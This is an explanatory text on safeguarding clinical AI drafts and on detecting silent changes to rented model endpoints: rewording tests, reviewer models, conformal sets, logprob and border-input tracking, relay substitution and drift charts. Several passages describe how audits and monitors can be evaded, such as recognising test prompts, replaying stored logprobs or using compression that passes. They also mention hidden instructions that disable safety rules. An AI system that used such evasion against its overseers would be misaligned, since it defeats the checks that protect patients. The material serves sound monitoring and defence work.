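Rerunning the same message cannot show whether its wording decided the answer. Suppose ten runs of "I get dizzy when I stand up" all produce "call today", while ten runs of "I think I'm kind of dizzy when I stand up" all produce "wait until Thursday". The answers to each wording have an entropy of zero, so the conflict appears only when the software pools all 20. The pooled answers split evenly, giving an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

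### Changing the wording as well

*Perturb-and-compare* applies the paired test from the previous section to each live message. The software makes several rewordings of the message, runs each through the full template, sorts the drafts by the advice they give and raises a flag if they disagree. Feature squeezing does much the same for images. If every wording gets the same number of runs, the pooled entropy divides into two parts:

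total entropy = average entropy within each wording + entropy due to the wording

In the example, the first part is zero, so the wording accounts for the whole 0.69.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared running one wording of a question several times with running several wordings once each. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 trivia questions. With six runs of a single wording, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.756. With one run of each of six wordings, the AUROC rose to 0.803, about the same as for twelve runs of a single wording (0.801). On another 1,000 questions, from real web searches, varying the wording raised the AUROC less, from 0.602 to 0.620. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so a clinic would have to repeat the comparison on its own system.

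The check is good at catching advice that few other wordings would produce. Suppose 80% of reasonable wordings lead to "call", but the patient's wording leads to "wait". If the rewordings are independent, the chance that five of them all also lead to "wait" is 0.2^5, or 0.03%. But if 95% of wordings lead to the wrong advice, five rewordings will all lead to it 77% of the time, and the draft will pass.

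A hospital with 2,000 messages a week has to produce the rewordings and generate 12,000 drafts, six per message. It could limit the check to drafts that advise waiting, where a mistake is most dangerous.

Another weakness of live rewordings is that no clinician checks them first. If a language model changed the meaning as often as in the triage study described earlier (8 of 60 rewrites), a set of five rewordings would have about a 50% chance of including a faulty one. Lightly rewording a sentence is easier than that study's task, but false alarms are still likely.

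A language model that rewords the question can also remove the problem the check is meant to detect. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) used rewordings to find ambiguous questions. Letting a language model paraphrase the questions freely, instead of applying a transformation that ignores meaning, lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. A free paraphrase can keep only one of the question's meanings, and then all the answers agree. Fixed substitutions, such as synonyms from a list, avoid this but cover fewer of the ways patients write.

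### Fixed rules

Software can detect some errors without running the system a second time. A rule compares values from the draft and the chart with a limit that clinicians have set, and blocks the draft if it breaks the limit. If a draft tells an adult to take 1 g of paracetamol every four hours, the software calculates a daily dose of 6 g, which is above the usual maximum of 4 g. To catch a draft that recommends amoxicillin when the chart records a penicillin allergy, the rule needs a table that lists amoxicillin as a penicillin.

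Rules can also require certain content. The hospital could require every reply about a new symptom to give a level of urgency and say when to seek emergency help. Rules like this would catch some omissions, which human reviewers find hard to notice. They would also catch format changes like the one that broke GPT-4's programs in 2023.

A rule always gives the same result for the same output and costs almost nothing to run. However, the software first has to extract the dose from free text, and a language model doing the extraction can misread the draft. Rules that search the patient's message for words such as "dizzy" also miss misspellings, so rules work better on structured chart data.

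"Call us today" and "You should wait" are both allowed replies, so a general rule can't detect a change from one to the other. The hospital could add a rule that anyone who gets dizzy within two weeks of starting a blood pressure drug must get a call. But that rule would replace the model's decision, and clinicians can't write one for every complaint.

### Checking statements against the patient's record

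A draft can also contain a false fact about the patient, such as a dose of 10 mg when the chart lists 5 mg. To find such errors, software splits the draft into statements, looks up each one in the patient's record and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this check in a *diagnostic harness*, software that controls when a model may submit a diagnosis. The model has to support each diagnosis with passages copied from numbered entries in the patient's record. The harness checks whether each cited entry contains the exact words quoted. If a quotation fails, the model gets one chance to correct it. The harness doesn't submit a diagnosis without a valid quotation.

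Exact matching catches invented quotations very reliably, but a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion. A draft could quote "Blood pressure 95/60" word for word from the chart and still advise waiting. The check also accepts a false entry planted in the record, and it does not detect important facts that the draft leaves out.

### A second model as reviewer

Whether the evidence supports the conclusion is harder to check with a rule, so developers often give this task to another language model. This second model receives the record and the proposed answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. A model can also review its own answer before showing it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this self-review as one of several layers of protection.

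The main weakness of using a second model as the reviewer is that similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of those. Then 2% of patients get a wrong draft that has passed review. If the reviewer tends to misread the same messages as the first model, it might miss 70% of the wrong drafts, which would raise the figure to 7%. In the experiments with hidden instructions described earlier, a second copy of the model failed to protect three of the four models. A hospital can estimate how often the reviewer misses the first model's errors by testing it on real ones, since errors that staff invent may be easier to spot.

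Feng and colleagues built a harness that uses the same model as author and reviewer, in separate conversations. They tested it on published case reports, revealing the findings one at a time. On 200 cases, removing the reviewer and the quotation check together lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 percentage points in five models and made wrong diagnoses submitted too early about twice as common. This test did not measure their separate effects.

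Review had the opposite effect on ordinary exam-style questions, where the model has all the information from the start. On one set, accuracy was 2.2 to 7.8 points lower with the reviewer. A rejection can't lead to a better answer here because no further findings arrive, and an unanswered question counts as wrong. The loss therefore comes mostly from right answers that the reviewer blocked. The accuracy figures don't show how many wrong answers it also blocked, a number that matters more to a clinic that can pass rejected cases to a person.

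### What the harness did to answer flips

Feng and colleagues used 1,050 case reports with an average of about 26 findings each. After every finding, the model had to choose one of ten diagnoses or wait for more evidence. Besides the reviewer and the quotation check, the harness supplied reference pages on how to tell similar diseases apart. The ranges below cover five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

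| What the researchers measured | Model alone | Model with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after inserting repeated, irrelevant or reworded findings | 8.3–31.7% | 1.1–3.8% |
| Flips after putting the same findings in another order | 28.5–44.5% | 0.9–4.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis submitted after a strongly misleading finding | 27.4–66.4% | 6.0–15.5% |
| Accuracy on the unaltered cases | 34.2–60.9% | 62.9–85.3% |

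These reductions are large. The inserted findings in the first row should not have changed the diagnosis. A case also counted as a flip if the model gave a diagnosis for only one of the two versions. This inflates the starting figures for Opus 4.8, which on its own gave no diagnosis for 59.8% of the unaltered cases.

Some of the improvement has little to do with checking. In the 200-case test, the researchers showed Opus only its last two actions and changed the format of its responses, without adding the reference pages or the reviewer. Its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0%. With the full harness, it reached 86.5%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same changes lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 57.5%, and adding the reference pages and reviewer then raised it to 75.5%.

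Waiting for enough evidence probably explains part of the drop in flips. Nine models tested without the harness gave different outcomes in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases when the order of the findings changed. Among pairs in which the model had waited for the decisive finding in both orders, the rate was at most 20.6%. The comparison is rough because the cases were not the same, but it suggests that a model that answers too early is more easily swayed by what it reads first. Waiting may help less with a patient's message, which arrives all at once.

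### Sets of answers with a stated coverage

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. It needs a probability for each option and past cases with known answers.

Suppose the hospital has 99 messages for which clinicians have decided the right advice. For each message, the software computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the right advice, so a worse error gets a higher score. To cover 90% of patients, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for any new message includes every option with a probability of at least 15%.

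If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

If the system gives "call today" 70%, "wait until Thursday" 22% and "emergency department" 8%, the set contains "call today" and "wait until Thursday". The software can then hold back the draft and ask a clinician to choose. As Feng and colleagues note, a method for robots called KnowNo similarly asks for help when the set doesn't identify a single action. Near ties, where a small change in wording is most likely to flip the advice, tend to produce sets with two options. If the system is confident but wrong, the set contains only the wrong option and the software doesn't warn anyone.

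The 90% is an average over all patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sets could contain the right advice for 880 of 950 routine cases and only 20 of 50 emergencies, and the average would still be 90%. The hospital can calibrate emergencies separately, but it needs enough past emergencies. Chance also moves the actual coverage by about 3 percentage points either way with 99 calibration cases, and by about 1 point with 1,000.

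The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. *Drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answers, breaks this assumption, and so does a model update. Suppose an update makes the system overconfident, so that the right advice gets less than 15% in a quarter of cases instead of a tenth. Coverage falls to 75%, but the software still reports 90%. The sets may even become smaller, which would look like an improvement. The hospital can detect the loss only by checking new cases with known answers, so it has to keep collecting them and recalibrate after every update.

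### Warnings that people stop reading

A check with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital writes 2,000 drafts a week, of which 200 are wrong, and sets its check to flag 20% of the correct drafts. If the scores of correct and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.79 would flag about 62% of the wrong drafts. Staff would see about 124 correct warnings and 360 false ones. At an AUROC of 0.658, the best result for semantic entropy on the medical images, they would see about 80 correct warnings and 360 false ones.

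Clinicians who find nothing wrong in three of every four flagged drafts will start to skip the warnings, as nurses' complaints about vague sensor alerts at UC Davis Health suggest. Adding checks makes this worse, because five independent checks that each flag 5% of correct drafts would together flag 23% of them. Clinicians may also read unflagged drafts less carefully, and 76 of the wrong drafts in the first example carry no flag.

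The hospital can reserve interruptions for serious and well-defined problems, such as an excessive dose. When drafts only disagree with each other, it can hold them back and let the clinician write from a blank page. This loses some of the time the system was meant to save, but the clinician sees no wrong suggestion that could trigger automation bias. Before switching a check on, the hospital can run it silently for a few weeks and count how many flags clinicians judge to be justified.

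Warnings may work better when they concern the case at hand, like the traffic-light ratings in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial described earlier.

### Which check catches which failure

None of these checks compares today's answer with last month's. After a silent update, all ten reruns come from the new version and may agree on advice the old version would not have given.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
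| Repeated sampling | Advice that varies by chance | Advice that depends on the wording, and errors that recur every time |
| Perturb-and-compare | Advice that depends on the wording | Errors common to all the wordings, and hidden instructions that survive rewording |
| Fixed rules | Excessive doses, recorded allergies, missing fields | Wrong advice that breaks no rule |
| Record check | Invented or altered facts about the patient | False entries in the record, and facts left out of the draft |
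| Reviewer model | Conclusions that the evidence does not support | Errors that both models make |
| Conformal prediction | Close calls between the listed options | Confident errors, and loss of coverage through drift |

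## Detecting that a remote model has changed

A hospital that rents a model over a network cannot inspect its weights, but it can save the answers from when the system passed its release test and send the same messages again later. The new answers may differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose that in January 70 of 100 drafts told a dizzy patient to call, and in June 62 of 100 did. Two samples from an unchanged system would differ by at least that much about 23% of the time.

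Deciding whether such a difference is real is a two-sample problem. Let P be the probabilities that the system gave to all possible answers in January, and Q the probabilities in June. The test calculates a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if P = Q. Researchers have built such tests on whole texts, logprobs and single tokens, and monitoring a model for a year costs from hundreds of dollars down to a few cents.

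### Comparing whole texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of ordinary text, so their method works on any endpoint, the network address at which a provider offers a model. Their software lines up two texts and counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity of two old texts) + (average similarity of two new texts) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new text)

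Suppose two January drafts match at 60% of positions on average, two June drafts at 62%, and a January draft and a June draft at only 55%. The distance is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To get a p-value, the software shuffles the drafts between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

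In simulations with 25 prompts and ten texts per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five open models with a median success rate of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test prompts do not have to concern the task that changed. When the researchers trained a Llama model further on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, although its prompts asked only for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

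Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. Eleven endpoints failed, whereas at their 1% error rate they would expect at most about 0.3 failures by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this and say the company did not see the results before publication.

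A large distance does not prove that the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

### One token and its logprobs

Each audit by Gao and colleagues cost less than a dollar, but a hospital that wants to catch a change within a day has to keep sampling. Counting words is also inefficient because it takes many answers to detect a small change. If the probability of a word falls from 61% to 55%, a tester needs about 1,100 answers from each date for an 80% chance of noticing. If the endpoint returns logprobs, the tester can read the probability from a single answer, apart from small variations caused by server load.

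Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat the request N times at each date and average each token's logprob. Their test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here n is the number of distinct tokens in the lists, and a(i) and b(i) are token i's average logprobs on the first and second dates. If a token is missing from one list, the software fills in the lowest logprob on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.

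Take an invented example with two tokens and four requests at each date:

| Token | January | Average | June | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Hello" | −1.20, −1.22, −1.18, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. If nothing had changed, the labels "January" and "June" would be arbitrary, and each of the 70 ways to divide the eight responses into two labeled groups of four would be equally likely to give a large S. Only the true division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.15, since every other division mixes the months and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. With more responses there are too many divisions to check, so the software tries a random selection.

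To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, with 290 altered copies of five open models. They trained some copies further on between 1 and 512 examples, and in others deleted weights or added random noise. The AUROC below measures how well each method's score separates changed copies from unchanged ones:

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
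| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra exam questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap, so the lead in accuracy over the exam questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The costs are for one request per prompt each hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting the benchmark's ten responses per prompt takes ten hours.

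Logprob tracking reliably detected a change when about 0.1% of a model's weights were deleted, while model equality testing did so only when half were deleted. All the methods had difficulty detecting further training with LoRA, which uses less compute than ordinary training and changed the weights far less.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At that rate, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they instead compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so they would not have flagged the example above,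 where S was 0.15.

Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three changes affected models with public weights, where a customer might expect the same name to guarantee the same model everywhere.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 suspected changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and their causes are unknown. At least one was probably superficial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a change in the tokenizer.

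The true number could also be higher. The threshold excludes small changes, and comparing adjacent days can miss a change that a provider phases in over several weeks. A hospital can reduce this risk by also comparing each week with a fixed sample from the day it approved the system.

### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the output tokens. A *border input* is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

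The method rests on a theorem about how the signal from a tiny change to a model's weights compares with the noise of random sampling as the temperature approaches zero. If a single token has the highest score, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero, because the model picks that token both before and after the change. If at least two tokens tie for the highest score, the ratio grows without limit for almost every change, because even a tiny change breaks the tie and the model then picks the same token every time.

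Rounding and variations in server load make exact ties common enough to find by trial and error, although in theory they should almost never occur because scores can take any value. The software sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Once it has five such prompts, it samples each 50 times as a reference. To check for a change later, it sends each prompt three more times and compares the proportions of the answers with those in the reference.

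Suppose a prompt produced "The" in 26 of 50 reference samples and "A" in the other 24. After the model changes, three new samples all produce "The". An unchanged model would give three identical answers about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of a change. If five such prompts each give three identical answers, the probability of that happening with an unchanged model is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

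On an extended TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT detected even a single step of further training with an AUROC of 0.87.

The researchers then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they let some models write out their reasoning first. They could not start the search on two Amazon endpoints because the service hid the reasoning and with it the first token. The sample included only cheap endpoints, at an average price of no more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the success rate for expensive flagship models may differ.

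Border inputs for one model seldom work for another, so the hospital must repeat the search after every update it accepts. This adds little expense, because the search costs less than half a cent per endpoint on average.

If the provider made its arithmetic fully repeatable, there would be no border inputs. The hospital could then compare long replies word for word, since any difference would reveal a change.

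### When the name stays and the model goes

In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, and eight changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar replacement of DeepSeek-V3, but this is unconfirmed.

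A version label is thus only a claim by the provider. Labels are still useful, because a provider that publishes its changes tells customers when to retest, and reading a changelog takes little effort. Without a changelog, customers can detect changes only by measurement.

The trial counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. This rule filters out brief disturbances but would also have excluded the three-day fault in Anthropic's Opus models. A hospital has reason to use a shorter period, even though that would mean more false alarms to investigate.

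### Providers that recognise the test

These methods work best with providers that treat test requests like all others. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x", send it to the old model and answer patients' messages with a cheaper one. It could also store the old logprobs and return those. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught using them would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A provider can also block the method without deceit. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own service.

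In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make their test requests hard to recognise by using real questions that people had asked ChatGPT. They send each question once to the endpoint and 100 times to their own copy of the genuine model. They then rank each token in a reply by how likely the genuine model was to produce it, and average the logarithms of those ranks to score the reply. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 63 of the 100 local replies, its percentile is 0.63.

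If both models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to land at any percentile, so over many questions the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose words that the genuine one ranks lower, and its percentiles bunch towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the unevenness. With n percentiles sorted from lowest to highest as r(1) to r(n), the statistic is

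ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

Four evenly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. Percentiles of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. Values above roughly 0.46 occur by chance only 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that diverts some of its requests to another model, and averaged the detection rate over all diverted shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety rules. For 4-bit compression it was 39% to 64%, mostly better than model equality testing. For 8-bit compression of Gemma and Mistral models it was about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. A supplier could therefore use 8-bit compression and still pass the test, even though such compression flipped one or two decisions in a hundred in the experiments described earlier.

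The researchers' test was less sensitive to formatting than model equality testing, which flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, model equality testing flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials. Their test requires a local copy of the genuine model, so it cannot be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini. They also did not try it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

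### Resellers of other companies' models

A relay resells access to many companies' models through a single address. It can profit by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such unofficial services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, using a program that matches each endpoint's replies to the most similar known model. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

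On US medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints had matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the identity check, so that check alone would not have detected the problem. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, which could be the settings or software around the right model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a cheaper test that needs no local copy. The researchers ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the options they favour differ from model to model. If the official endpoint returns "7" in 600 of 1,000 requests and the relay returns it in 15 of 50, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers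 use five such prompts, 50 times each, and combine the five p-values in a way that gives the smallest ones the most weight, so one prompt can expose a substitute even if the other four don't.

The evaluation covered all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models with another. At 250 requests, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct for each of the four claimed models examined in detail. An audit of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for reusable reference answers.

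The test often rejected endpoints that were running the right model with different settings. After moderate changes, such as an added instruction to answer in JSON, it rejected DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69% of audits after each minor change. These rejections are false alarms for someone who wants to prove fraud, but a hospital would want to know that the settings had changed.

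A relay could easily spot 250 requests to choose a colour or a number and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

### Proof of which model ran

A provider that wants to be trusted can offer evidence with each answer. *Sable* (2026) lists four sources of such evidence: special hardware, recomputation by others, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proof.

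To check a remote model by recomputing its outputs, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model. In Token-DiFR, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, the auditor reruns a message on that copy with the same random seed and compares the tokens with those the provider returned. Each check takes roughly one more run, but the auditor can check a random sample of real messages, which the provider cannot identify in advance. If 10% of answers come from another model, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of those answers.

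Customers can check a cryptographic proof without having the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the output from the given input. According to *Sable*, anyone can check such a proof at any later time, and no other kind of evidence rests solely on cryptographic assumptions.

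Proving an inference cryptographically takes a lot of computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds of proving for each pass through the model. At one pass per token, a draft reply of 200 tokens would take almost two days. That estimate may be too high, because proving time depends mostly on the size of the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for TinyLlama only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. A system that proves a whole reply at once could therefore need far less time per token, though it would still be much too slow for a clinician waiting for a draft.

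Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. The lightweight scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole computation, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding 0.97% to the provider's running time for Llama 2 and 0.12% to the customer's. Both schemes depend on the provider's cooperation, and their designers made the measurements themselves.

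Even a perfect proof can miss changes that affect a hospital. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider has to convert the model first, and *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment to the converted model does not certify that it behaves like the original. The proof also does not check whether the input was altered. If a supplier's software adds a new instruction to the patient's message, the committed weights will process the altered text and the proof will still be valid.

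### Faults that affect only some requests

A hospital sending one test request an hour would have hit Anthropic's routing fault about once every five days while the fault affected 0.8% of requests. If logprobs from the wrong server differed by 2 on average, one such response among 24 would raise S by about 0.08. Even if the fault had stayed at its worst level, 16% of requests, S would have risen by only about 0.3, far below the field study's threshold of 1.0.

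Checking individual responses works better than averaging them for such faults, because one response that differs by 2 stands out among 23 that barely vary. The hospital still needs to send about 370 requests for a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, if each request has the same chance of going to the wrong server. Anthropic's sticky routing broke that condition, so one account's tests could all have reached healthy servers.

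Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests sent to another model from the mix of the models' most common answers. When half of the requests went to another model, their typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. They simulated these results from stored answers and have not tested the method on a live relay that mixes models. With an error of 3 points, the method could not detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

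The tests also have to go through the product that people use, as the Claude Code changes showed. A clinic that gets its drafts through a record system may be unable to send the model an "x" or to see logprobs or single tokens. It can instead create a fictitious patient, send the same few messages through the portal every week and compare the drafts by model equality testing. This costs more and detects fewer changes than testing the model directly, but it also covers the prompt template and the routing.

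### After an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether patients are worse off. The next step is to rerun the paired test from the last release, count the harmful flips and ask the supplier for an explanation. If the harmful flips exceed the hospital's limit, the hospital can switch off the drafts until the supplier responds.

The paired test is expensive and needs clinicians' time, so the cheap tests are most useful for deciding when to run it. A hospital should also rerun the paired test on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, to limit how long a change can go unnoticed if the cheap tests miss it. A test of the first token, for example, cannot detect a change in how the model ends its replies, so a month without alarms does not rule out such a change.

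## Monitoring a clinical system across many patients

Saved test messages get the same answers for as long as the model stays the same, even if the patients have changed. A new infection, a new laboratory method or a new referral rule can make an unchanged model less accurate. To notice that, a hospital has to follow its real patients, and it can track four things:

| Measure | When it is available | Example | Main weakness |
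|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Patients' ages, laboratory tests ordered | Many changes do no harm |
| Output rate | At once | Share of patients with a sepsis alert | Opposite flips cancel out |
| Agreement with clinicians | Hours or days later | Share of drafts that staff accept | Clinicians may follow the system's errors |
| Outcomes | Days to months later | Sepsis, death | Treatment changes them |

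### Measuring a change in the patients

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that Gao and colleagues applied to texts, works for patients too. Suppose the similarity of two patients is 1 if they belong to the same age group and 0 if they do not. The formula then reduces to

MMD = Σ (p(i) − q(i))²

where p(i) is the share of patients in group i during a baseline period and q(i) is their share now. As with texts, shuffling the patients between the two periods shows how large a distance chance would produce.

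*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. About 6% of the patients were 18 to 35 years old and 62% were 65 or over, leaving 32% in between. The researchers simulated drift by replacing part of a sample with patients from one group. Replacing 5% with young patients changes the shares, from youngest to oldest, to 10.7%, 30.4% and 58.9%. The squared distance between the original and new shares is then 0.047² + 0.016² + 0.031², or about 0.003. Replacing 30% with patients aged 65 or over gives about 0.023, more than six times as much.

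Yet Kore and colleagues' detector, which compared image features and model outputs, picked up the 5% change in young patients but picked up the change in older patients only when it reached the full 30%. They could not explain the difference. This kind of detector responds to whatever changes the images and outputs most, which may not be the largest change in the population. A hospital that already knows which characteristics matter, such as age or ward, should therefore also track them directly.

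### A control chart, step by step

Suppose a sepsis model scores 500 patients a week and normally raises an alert for 8% of them, or about 40, and then the rate rises to 10%, or about 50. At the normal rate, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 6.1, so a week with ten extra alerts is only 1.65 standard deviations above normal and would probably go unnoticed. A simple chart that warns at three standard deviations above normal would warn only at 59 or more alerts, which happens in about one week in ten at the new rate.

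A *cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart* adds up small excesses from week to week. If x(t) is the number of alerts in week t, the running total is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − 40 − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. It is usually half the shift the hospital wants to detect, so k is 5 alerts here. The total, C, never falls below zero, so a run of quiet weeks cannot mask a later rise. The chart signals when C reaches a threshold h, often set at about five standard deviations, which is 30 alerts here. At 50 alerts a week, C rises from zero by 5 each week, and the chart signals in the sixth week. Chance can make the signal come a few weeks earlier or later. A second chart, which adds up shortfalls, detects a falling rate.

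A lower threshold detects the change sooner but produces more false alarms. If the counts vary only by chance, a threshold of 30 gives a false alarm less than once a century. A threshold of 15 detects the change in three or four weeks and gives a false alarm roughly every three or four years. Real counts also rise and fall with the seasons, so false alarms will be more frequent than this at both thresholds.

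This chart cannot distinguish sicker patients from a changed model. A risk-adjusted version compares each output with p, the expected probability of a positive output for that patient. To test whether the odds of a positive output have doubled, it adds ln 2 − ln(1 + p) to the total for a positive output and subtracts ln(1 + p) for a negative one. A positive output adds more when it was less expected, 0.62 if p was 8% and 0.29 if p was 50%.

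Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran such charts on stored chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, using two commercial AI products. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring platform. At the one site with usable data, 898 X-rays produced signals for four findings, such as a mass in the middle of the chest, although neither supplier had updated its model. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would give about four false alarms. The charts also adjusted only for age and sex, so other differences between patients could also have caused signals.

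### When the rate stays the same

Suppose a sepsis model would raise alerts for 40 of 500 patients, but an update removes 15 of those alerts and adds alerts for 15 other patients. The alert rate is still 8%, so a chart of it stays flat, although 30 patients got a different result. If some of the 15 patients who lost alerts have sepsis, staff get no prompt to treat them. Tampering with a few patients' records can also leave the rate unchanged.

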